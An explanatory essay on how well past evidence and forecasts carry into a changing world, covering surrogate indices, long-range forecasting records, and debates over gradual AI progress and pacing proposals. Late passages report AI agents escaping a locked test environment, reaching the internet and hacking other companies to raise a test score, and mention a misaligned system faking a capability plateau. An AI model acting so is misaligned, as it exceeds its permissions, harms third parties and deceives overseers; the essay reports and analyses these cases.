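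The economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalising is much less of a problem than Vivalt's results suggest and isn't convinced by Vivalt's way of measuring it, according to *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The studies also differ in place, staff and design as well as date, so the figures can't show how quickly results stop applying. They do show that two programmes with the same name, run in the same decade, can have quite different effects.

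### Using early outcomes to stand in for late ones

Some effects take decades to appear. If the council hopes that better attendance will raise earnings at age thirty, it will have to wait about twenty years to see whether it did so for today's ten-year-olds. Evaluators often avoid the wait by measuring a surrogate, which is an early measure that predicts the late outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

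*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early outcomes to predict a late one. Researchers take an older dataset that records both early and late outcomes for the same people, and use it to estimate the average late outcome Y among people with early outcomes S and background characteristics X. This prediction, written E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the new trial and compare its average in the treated and untreated groups.

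Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 3. In the older data, each extra point in maths is associated with £100 more in annual earnings at age thirty, and each extra point in reading with £50 more. The predicted effect on earnings is 4 × £100 + 3 × £50 = £550 a year.

The method makes three assumptions. The new trial must compare like with like, which randomising ensures. The programme must affect the late outcome only through the early outcomes that researchers recorded, which is called surrogacy. Small classes might also make children more confident, for example, which a maths test would not measure. People with the same early outcomes and background must also have the same late outcomes, on average, in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues call this comparability, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes it as a requirement that the link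 be stable across samples. The £550 is right only if a point in maths is worth as much to today's children when they grow up as it was to the earlier ones.

This is premise 3 of the argument, and it is hard to satisfy because evidence about long-term outcomes is old. To learn how scores at age ten predict earnings at thirty, researchers have to study people who were ten at least twenty years ago. Outcomes further ahead require even older data.

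Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In a randomised trial with 5,445 participants in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers tried to estimate this average from only the first eighteen months of Riverside data, using the link between early and later outcomes among 13,725 people at three other Californian sites. The index gave 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those eighteen months would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the effect faded. An index based on only the first three months gave 1.1.

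The estimate came out well even though their own check rejected the assumption that the sites were comparable. Among people with the same early record and background, later employment in Riverside differed from that at the other sites by about 1.1 points, more than chance would readily explain. When they dropped the assumption, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4, so almost all the estimate's precision depends on it. They could run the check only because they already had the later outcomes. The four sites also went through the same years in the same state, so a recession would have affected all of them. The test therefore shows that the link between early and later outcomes can hold across places, but not whether it holds from one decade to the next.

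Results elsewhere are mixed. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with observed two-month results in 200 experiments at Netflix. They agreed about 95% of the time on whether there was a statistically significant effect. But about four in five of the two-month results weren't significant, so much of the agreement comes from cases where neither showed a significant effect. Two months on one company's service is also a very stable setting for an evaluation.

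Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the approach on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The estimates tended to be too low whichever version of the method they used. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains why the index can also predict too much. People may receive further investment after the early outcomes, and an index based on older data will attribute the gains from that investment to the early outcomes. Because errors are possible in both directions, evaluators can't just apply a standard correction.

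Organisations also cannot easily reuse an index for a different kind of action. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws lessons from industry, warns that an index from an experiment on notifications could be very misleading for an experiment on how a service ranks its content. To learn an index from experiments alone, an organisation needs at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components, and many organisations have too few.

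A surrogate can also stop working because people know about it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe how, once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, which changes the relations the original study measured. Athey and colleagues point out that if people who clicked on informative adverts often went on to buy something, an index based on clicks will rate a clickbait advert highly even though it sells nothing. They recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the website, because an advertiser will find it harder to raise all of them without also raising sales.

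### What if evaluation is poor even in a stable world?

Much of what goes wrong in evaluation has nothing to do with the world changing. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) used estimates from earlier economic studies to predict those from later ones, and found that the uncertainty researchers report does not match how often the predictions fail. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, which draws on 86 published studies of research itself, finds that differences in study design and statistical analysis cause at least as much variation in results as sampling does, while differences between the populations studied cause less. If researchers' choices produce that much disagreement, much of it would remain even if the world didn't change.

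The practical gains from a single evaluation may be small too. Vivalt estimates that a typical evaluation improves policy decisions by only about 0.1–0.3%, or 4.6% if it is among the first on its topic and the alternative is very different. She adds that many people can use the same result, so its total value is higher. More encouragingly, *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* examines 16 collections of studies from various fields and finds that most statistically significant results seem to have the right sign.

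How much stability matters depends on how large the error from change is compared with the ordinary errors, and on how many studies there are. Suppose a study's ordinary errors typically put it off by 10 points, and a change in the world since the study adds an independent error of 3 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 points. In a perfectly stable world, it would still be 10.

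Now suppose there are sixteen such studies with independent ordinary errors. Averaging them cuts the ordinary error to 10/√16 = 2.5. But all sixteen took place before the world changed, so averaging doesn't reduce the 3 points of error from change, and the total is about 3.9. If the world had stayed the same, the total would be 2.5, more than a third lower. If the error from change were 20 points, the average of the sixteen studies would be off by about 20.2, only slightly better than the 22.4 for a single study.

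A charity with only one rough study of its programme loses little accuracy when it plans for a moderately different world, because it knew little about the programme's effect to begin with. A charity with a long record of good trials loses more, unless the programme's effect depends on things that are unlikely to change, as it does with bed nets.

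## How fast does the ability to predict fall, and does stability slow the fall?

If knowledge of the present goes out of date as the world changes, forecasts should become less accurate over longer periods, and accuracy should fall more slowly where little changes. Researchers can check both by comparing old forecasts with what happened. They have done this fairly often for forecasts of up to a few years, but much less often for forecasts of ten or twenty-five years, which matter to someone planning a long campaign.

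### Did experts' accuracy fall to chance?

The best-known evidence is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 27,450 predictions by 284 experts. For a typical question, the experts gave separate probabilities that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next few years.

An article in Communications of the ACM reports that these experts did no better than random guessing. In a later book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock himself wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which is a much weaker claim. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the decline smaller than he had expected from hearing Tetlock's claim.

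Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely their probabilities match how often things happen, so that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well they tell events that will happen from those that won't. According to the notes to Muehlhauser's review on Open Philanthropy's website, the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted, which measures discrimination, fell from about 16% to 13%. For people forecasting outside their own field, it fell from 14% to 13%, so specialists had a small advantage in discrimination on the shorter forecasts and none on the longer ones.

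Accuracy therefore didn't fall to chance within five years, though it was rather low to begin with. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, accept that the experts struggled to beat outsiders, or simple extrapolation from how often such things had happened before. But they deny that Tetlock's 2005 study showed experts to be no better than "dart-tossing chimps", or that it showed forecasting beyond five years to be futile. The study had almost no data on forecasts that far ahead.

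How quickly accuracy falls also depends on who is forecasting. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, most questions looked only one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% about as often as random guesses would be. The project's best performers, called superforecasters, did substantially better at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125.

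### Why is the longer record hard to read?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts, including their subject and where they were published. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-term forecasts and those made with quantitative methods were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the sample was about 300 forecasts, and an extension that checked 1,055 also found that short-term forecasts were more accurate.

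Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 of them, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 36% for longer ones. A forecast usually counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Because this allowance grows with the forecast's length, the success rate would stay constant if the typical error in years grew in proportion to that length. The results therefore don't show that accuracy stops falling after ten years.

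Muehlhauser doesn't think anyone should draw major conclusions from the study. It treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen, so it can count a correct forecast as an error. For example, a 1975 forecast correctly described the deep-space antennas that would be in use in 1985, but the study scored it as wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been there since 1972.

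Much of the older record has worse problems. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and nobody can score that without deciding what counts as reliable. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and they had little reason to be careful when nobody planned to check. There is also usually no simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, to compare the forecasts with, so a good score may only mean that the questions were easy.

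Change in the world also makes old forecasts harder to score. Some of the forecasts Mullins checked were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist, and her team had to interpret these before scoring them. More than 40% of the forecasts that were otherwise specific enough to assess could not be verified, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of information. Forecasts are probably easiest to score when the things they describe still exist, so the record may make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is.

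Slow-moving subjects may be easier to predict. In Mullins's sample, 41% of forecasts about population succeeded, compared with 18% of forecasts about the economy. The people who will be forty in twenty-five years are already alive, which must make population easier to forecast. However, over half the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, a method that did rather badly overall, so the subject may not explain the whole gap.

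Forecasts about computing, however, suggest that a field can change quickly and still be predictable. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half were good and timely, but that about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. Few things changed more between 1967 and 2000 than computers, but they changed along sustained trends, and a forecaster who expects a trend to continue can be right about a future very different from the present.

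### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

The most direct test of whether stability helps prediction comes from a side exercise in Tetlock's project. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 to estimate the probability that various things would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group's 25-year forecasts could not be scored until 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues chose what they call slow-motion variables, which change in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. In both years they asked whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997 they also asked whether particular borders would change, through secession, force or negotiation. They left out countries like Iceland, where the answer was too obvious. Participants who had worked professionally on a topic counted as experts on it, and the others were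 well-educated generalists.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the gap between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If you give an event a 90% chance, you score 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A useful comparison is a rule that always gives change a 0% chance. Its average score is the share of cases that changed.

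| Topic and horizon | Experts | Generalists | "No change" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Experts were better than generalists at predicting which countries would go nuclear. Looking 25 years ahead, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and test nuclear weapons, and 9% to those that didn't. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. When experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

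Expertise didn't help people predict border changes. For borders that changed within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of change of 37% and generalists 41%. Both gave 14% for borders that didn't change. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), finds that nuclear experts outperformed generalists whatever probability a decision-maker might require before acting on a forecast, but border experts had no such lead.

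Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science relevant to nuclear weapons is better developed than the science relevant to border changes. Building a bomb takes nuclear engineering, which rests on well-defined principles, and nobody has comparable principles for secession. The experts also seem to have known what to look for, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it felt its existence was threatened. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

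This is impressive, but it rests on changes of status in only those three countries, and the study counts Pakistan and North Korea twice because it asked about them in both years. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers acknowledge that they helped the forecasters by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

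They also checked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts would still have led. But in 1997 the experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while generalists put it at 13%. If one had broken out in that time, the experts would have scored worse on the war questions, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. The experts' advantage on those questions depended on there being no nuclear war, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on experts because the world has been calm.

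Accuracy fell more slowly on the more stable topic, but partly because less changed there. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, and borders changed about twice as often. Always predicting no change also goes wrong more often where more things change, so a fairer measure is how much smaller the experts' errors were than that rule's. For nuclear weapons, they were about 70% smaller at ten years and 58% smaller at twenty-five. For borders, they were about 46% and 35% smaller. The experts did better on the more stable topic by this measure, but their advantage over the rule shrank by about the same amount on both. At five years, anyone who assumed that no country would go nuclear did as well as the experts. The comparison is rough, because the published scores are rounded and there are only two topics, but it suggests that much of the accuracy people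 get from stability comes from little happening, not from their knowledge lasting longer.

The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If a border has a 10% chance of changing in each five-year period, the chance that it changes within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. By this standard, forecasters who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave too low a chance for the longer periods. A planner who makes the same mistake will expect present conditions to last longer than her own short-term estimate implies.

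### What happens when an average shifts?

Economic statistics allow a larger test because they go back further. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series on growth, inflation, interest rates and similar subjects, covering roughly 150 years. They gave simple models only the data up to a certain year. Each model produced a range meant to contain the series' average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68% of the time.

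For series that tend to return to a long-run average, such as growth, a simple model did reasonably well. Half of its success rates were between 61% and 80% at ten years, and between 53% and 78% at twenty-five. At fifty years no model was well calibrated. Good calibration shows that a model's stated uncertainty was about right, but its ranges may still be too wide for a planner to use. Series that drift, such as interest rates, needed a different model, which predicts values near the latest figure.

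The kind of series matters a great deal because averages can move. Economists call a sudden, lasting change in an average a location shift. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, describe how such shifts lead to systematic failure, in which forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction.

Suppose unemployment has averaged 5% for decades, and each year it moves halfway back to its average. An economist builds a model based on this pattern. Then a major industry closes for good, and the average rises to 8%. Unemployment goes from 5% to 6.5% in the first year and 7.25% in the second. The economist's model has the halfway rule right but still uses 5% as the average. Her colleague has no model and predicts that unemployment each year will be the same as the year before.

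| Year after the shift | Actual unemployment | Model's forecast | Model's error | "Same as last year" | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 1.5 | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.25% | 5.75% | 1.5 | 6.5% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7.63% | 6.13% | 1.5 | 7.25% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 7.81% | 6.31% | 1.5 | 7.63% | 0.19 |

The model's forecasts are too low by 1.5 points every year until somebody corrects the average. From the second year on, it keeps predicting that unemployment will fall while unemployment rises. The colleague doesn't foresee the closure either, but the latest figure already includes most of the change, so his errors soon shrink.

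Copying the latest figure gives less accurate forecasts when the average hasn't changed. If a strike pushes unemployment to 8% for a single year and the average is still 5%, the model correctly predicts 6.5% for the next year and the colleague predicts 8%. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, work out when methods that adapt quickly are likely to do well, allowing for one-off jumps like this and for mistakes in the latest data.

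The colleague's advantage also depends on being able to forecast again each year. If both had made a single ten-year forecast before the closure, both would have predicted 5% and been wrong by about 3 points. A finance ministry that revises its budget every year can therefore gain a lot from adapting quickly, but a charity gains very little if it must choose a fifteen-year programme now and can't change it along the way.

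### How have forecasts of AI fared?

AI has been changing much faster than borders or nuclear arsenals. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI and other risks. Three years later the Institute scored their answers to the questions that had resolved.

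Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. Four of the questions asked how well AI would do by 2025 on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given a probability of about 25% to the results that AI achieved, and the superforecasters about 10%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The fast progress that both groups had failed to predict also continued, and by late 2026 AI was proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

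These AI forecasts looked only three years ahead, while the nuclear experts did well at a range of twenty-five years. The exact size of the gap means little, because the questions were so different and the four AI results probably shared a common cause. It is more telling that the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well when the past is a fair guide but may have held their estimates down in AI. Kahn and Wiener could do well on computers by expecting steady trends to continue, but that works only while the trends keep their old pace.

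The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now repeatedly surveys a large group of experts about AI. Many of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, so the accuracy of those forecasts is still unknown. Repeating the survey still shows how quickly experts revise their views, which matters in a field where a three-year-old forecast can be badly wrong.

### Predicting a condition and predicting an effect

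Almost all of this evidence is about predicting conditions, such as whether a country will have nuclear weapons, where a border will run, or how high unemployment will be. Moore doubted our ability to foresee the difference an action makes, which is a separate skill.

Suppose a diplomat is considering sanctions to stop a country from testing a bomb. One adviser puts the chance of a test at 60% with sanctions and 70% without, so she thinks sanctions reduce the risk by ten points. Another says 65% either way, so he thinks they have no effect. If the diplomat imposes sanctions, only the forecasts for that case, 60% and 65%, can be scored, and the advisers will get similar scores whatever happens. Over many such cases, both could build good records while disagreeing about whether sanctions work.

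In the unemployment example, the colleague who copies last year's figure forecasts better than the economist after the shift, but his method contains no causes, so he can't say what a job-training scheme would do. Hendry explains in *Seeing into the Future* that in a stationary world, one whose averages and patterns of variation stay fixed, models that include the relevant causes can be proved to forecast better than models that don't. In such a world, a good forecasting record is some evidence that the forecaster understands causes, but once averages shift, someone can forecast well while understanding little.

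It is also possible to know that an intervention will help without being able to forecast the problem it addresses. A doctor may have no idea how bad next winter's flu will be and still know from trials that a vaccine lowers her patients' risk. Similarly, people may be able to tell which AI policies would help even if forecasts of AI progress are poor. But if a policy's effect depends on how capable the systems are, errors in those forecasts will lead to errors in predicting its effect.

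A condition can be easy to predict and still be hard to change. A border that has stayed put through fifty years of wars and negotiations is easy to forecast, and it is probably hard to move for much the same reasons. If a planner wants to move it, the record that makes her confident about where it will be in 2040 also shows that other people have tried and failed.

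## Is gradual change the same as resemblance?

People who prefer to plan for a world like today's often expect both that little will have changed by the time a plan has to work and that changes will come slowly enough to deal with. These expectations are separate, because resemblance depends only on how much the world changes, while gradualness depends on how quickly and steadily it changes. A sudden change can begin in a world exactly like today's, and gradual changes can add up to a very different one. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast computing well in 1967 because it changed along steady trends, even though those trends led to a world that few people in 1967 would have recognised.

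### Six times the traffic

Suppose a port's customs office is planning its container checks for the next ten years. In one future, traffic grows by 20% a year and reaches about 6.2 times today's level (1.2¹⁰) after ten years. In another, traffic stays flat for almost ten years, then rises 6.2-fold overnight when a canal opens.

In the ninth year, just before the last step, the port with steady growth handles 1.2⁹, or about 5.2, times today's traffic. It has probably moved to a bigger yard, replaced its forms and hired a lot of new people, so a plan written today for that year will be badly out of date. At the canal port, the ninth year looks just like this one, so the office can picture conditions just before the change in detail and write a plan for them now.

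Afterwards the advantage switches to the port with steady growth. Its traffic reaches three times today's level in the sixth year, and the queue for inspection starts to block the road. The office has four years to fix that before traffic doubles again. The canal office faces the blocked road, the staff shortage and the new kinds of smuggling in the same week. It may have known the opening date for years, but it has never handled even twice its usual traffic, so it has had no chance to find out what problems heavier traffic causes.

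People who argue for favouring familiar worlds tend to assume both easy planning, as at the canal port, and easy correction, as at the other port. An office gets both only if traffic barely changes.

| Path and distance | At the port | What the office can plan today | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, short distance | Traffic grows 1% a year | Most of the ten years | Nearly everything, and the results stay useful |
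| One jump, short distance | A new ferry line adds 10% overnight | Everything up to the jump and most of what follows | Its usual methods beforehand, small repairs afterwards |
| Small steps, long distance | Traffic grows 20% a year | The first few years in detail, the rest in outline | Each step before the next, though early results go out of date |
| One jump, long distance | The canal opens | Everything up to the jump | Nothing at the new scale until the canal opens |

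Whether a change counts as gradual also depends on what people measure. Suppose a program can translate a manual for £500, a human translator charges £100, and the program's price falls by 20% a year. In the eighth year it drops below £100, and publishers switch within months. The translator's income falls suddenly, even though the program's price has fallen at the same rate throughout.

### One big decision or twenty small ones

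Karnofsky's Magma scenario, in which a company is about a year from transformative AI and little else has changed, is like the canal port. He admits that it implies a very rapid transition from a world like today's to a radically different one. He expects the real transition to be slower, though still much faster than most people imagine.

He studies the scenario anyway, partly because a fast transition is easier to picture, with the important choices falling in a short period when most things are still familiar. He finds it easiest to start with one momentous decision, such as whether to deploy a very powerful system, and later extend the analysis to a world where a company decides for the twentieth time that year whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous. He also thinks transitions will probably be faster if transformative AI comes sooner, which is the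 case he most wants people to have thought about in advance.

Extending the analysis from one decision to twenty is difficult. If each of twenty releases carries an independent 2% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A board that would refuse a single 33% risk might well approve a 2% risk twenty times. But after five releases, the company has seen how five systems behaved, while Magma's leaders have no comparable evidence.

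The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the slower path is more likely. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will have built a slightly weaker one, which will already have had large effects. He defined a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate. So AI changes the world more, and earlier, on the "slow" path than on the fast one. The critical period then begins in a world that has already had several years of extraordinary growth.

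Someone who expects smooth progress should therefore be less confident that a plan written today will suit the critical period, but more confident that people can correct it along the way.

### The continuity assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of AI systems at least as capable as 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The approach explicitly depends on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps.

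Shah and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about how fast capabilities rise from one year to the next. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could grow very quickly. They consider a simple model in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of computers. If the returns to research are above 1 in this model, each doubling of the software's efficiency takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the last. The tenth then takes 0.8⁹ of a year, or about seven weeks. Each step is still a doubling, but developers have far less time to test anything between the later steps.

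Nobody knows whether the returns are above or below 1. The estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, is 0.83, while the median for several other fields is above 1, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which would slow progress, and growth in the number of chips, which would speed it up. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses several such bottlenecks and finds none of them decisive. It warns that progress might accelerate just as dangerous capabilities emerge and earlier alignment techniques stop working.

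Some of the evidence for continuity comes from other technologies. When thousands of people are trying to improve something, the work divides into many parts, and a bottleneck in one part often limits the effect of a leap in another. Grace and colleagues searched history for exceptions and found several sudden jumps, some equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But the search was extensive, and Grace concluded that such a jump in AI is fairly unlikely.

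Broad measures of AI performance have also been fairly predictable. Shah and colleagues cite one study that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Another study extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points, a large error for a planner who needs to know whether a system will be dangerous.

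Progress on individual tasks is less orderly, and models sometimes fail at a task through several increases in scale before improving sharply. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where performance went from chance to above 90%, and their two examples involved roughly tenfold or larger increases in computing power. Some apparent jumps come from how the task is scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. As its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, its success rate on whole problems goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is only partly reassuring, because users care about whether the model solves the whole problem.

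They also looked at specific arguments that AI progress will jump. The one they take most seriously is that reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many new abilities at once. They expect little effect from this, since other fields have thresholds too and jumps there are still rare.

If the assumption holds, developers can prepare for whatever the next few increases in scale might plausibly bring, test those preparations on the systems they have, and repeat the process. They don't need safety methods that would work on arbitrarily powerful AI. Occasional surprises are acceptable if they are small and confined to a narrow skill, because a model that suddenly improves at one thing will usually lack the other abilities it would need to do serious harm. Shah and colleagues say that a fundamentally new way of building AI would require them to reconsider the whole approach.

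Gradual change gives developers time to prepare, but they may not use it well. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues suggested strengthening the closed environments that confine models, among other preparations. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

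### Why do people talk past each other about this?

Jan Kulveit's essay *Continuity Assumptions* begins with two drawings of a cliff. One shows a true break and the other a very steep slope, but from a distance they look the same. People who expect a break tend to sort AI systems into weak ones, which can neither kill everyone nor help solve alignment, and strong ones, which can do both. On that view, tests on weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones. People who expect a slope also expect systems in between, such as one that tries to deceive its developers but is bad at it. Researchers could learn from such a system and try again.

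Kulveit suspects that these expectations come mostly from how people have done mathematics and science all their lives, and much less from specific observations. A single new result therefore rarely changes anyone's mind, and smart people can usually fit it to what they already believed. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a break, debated in late 2021 after years of discussion, but Kulveit thinks they made very little progress towards agreement.

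People who expect continuous progress plan for a different world than people who expect a sudden break. Like Christiano, Kulveit thinks that if progress is continuous, "things will get weird before getting extremely weird", in politics as well as in technology. People who expect a break usually assume that politics will still be much like today's when the break comes.

The comments below the essay suggest a further reason for the confusion. One commenter says that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect people to be able to draw *some* smooth curve through AI progress afterwards, but don't expect it to be the curve that matters most in practice or think anyone can identify it beforehand. So people can agree that progress is continuous and still disagree about whether today's tests will apply to tomorrow's systems, much as the translator and the software company could both be right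 about what happened in the eighth year.

Another commenter imagines an AI that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. This growth is continuous, but it seems to offer none of the benefits Kulveit describes. Kulveit replies that developers with sensible oversight could stop at roughly human level. Someone else asks how the developers would know when to stop, since a misaligned system might fake a plateau.

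Gradual change is as bad as sudden change for anyone who needs longer to react than the change lasts. To judge whether change is gradual enough, planners have to compare the time between steps with the time they need to notice a problem and fix it. The customs office can cope with 20% growth a year if it can build a new yard in four years, but not if the yard takes ten.

### Keeping the steps small on purpose

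People can also try to lengthen the time between steps. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warn that automating AI research could make capabilities advance faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing progress together. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some state lawmakers wanted more, and a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

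Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, though progress would "still seem fast". His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using it to help build future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. In the doubling example, even 60 days is longer than the tenth step.

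Amodei still opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because AI companies are under pressure to keep up in the race. The article also reports that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

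The waits would probably delay powerful AI by much less than their total length. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. Waits of 60 days delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and waits of 14 days delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote could greatly reduce the risk.

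Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's result. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

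However, a waiting period is meant to give testers time as well as to delay superintelligence. Even if superintelligence arrives only four months later, testers get 60 days with each new model before anyone uses it to build the next, which testing in stages requires. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for this purpose. A company would register the exact model with an auditor and could then use it only for safety tests until a fixed period had passed.

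Under annawang's proposal, the company could continue training the model during the wait. If training had to stop, researchers would still find better methods, and the unused improvements would pile up. Suppose new methods make each half-yearly model 20% better than the last. After an eighteen-month pause in training, the next model could be 1.2³, or about 1.73, times as good as the last, so a rule meant to keep the steps small could produce a 73% jump.

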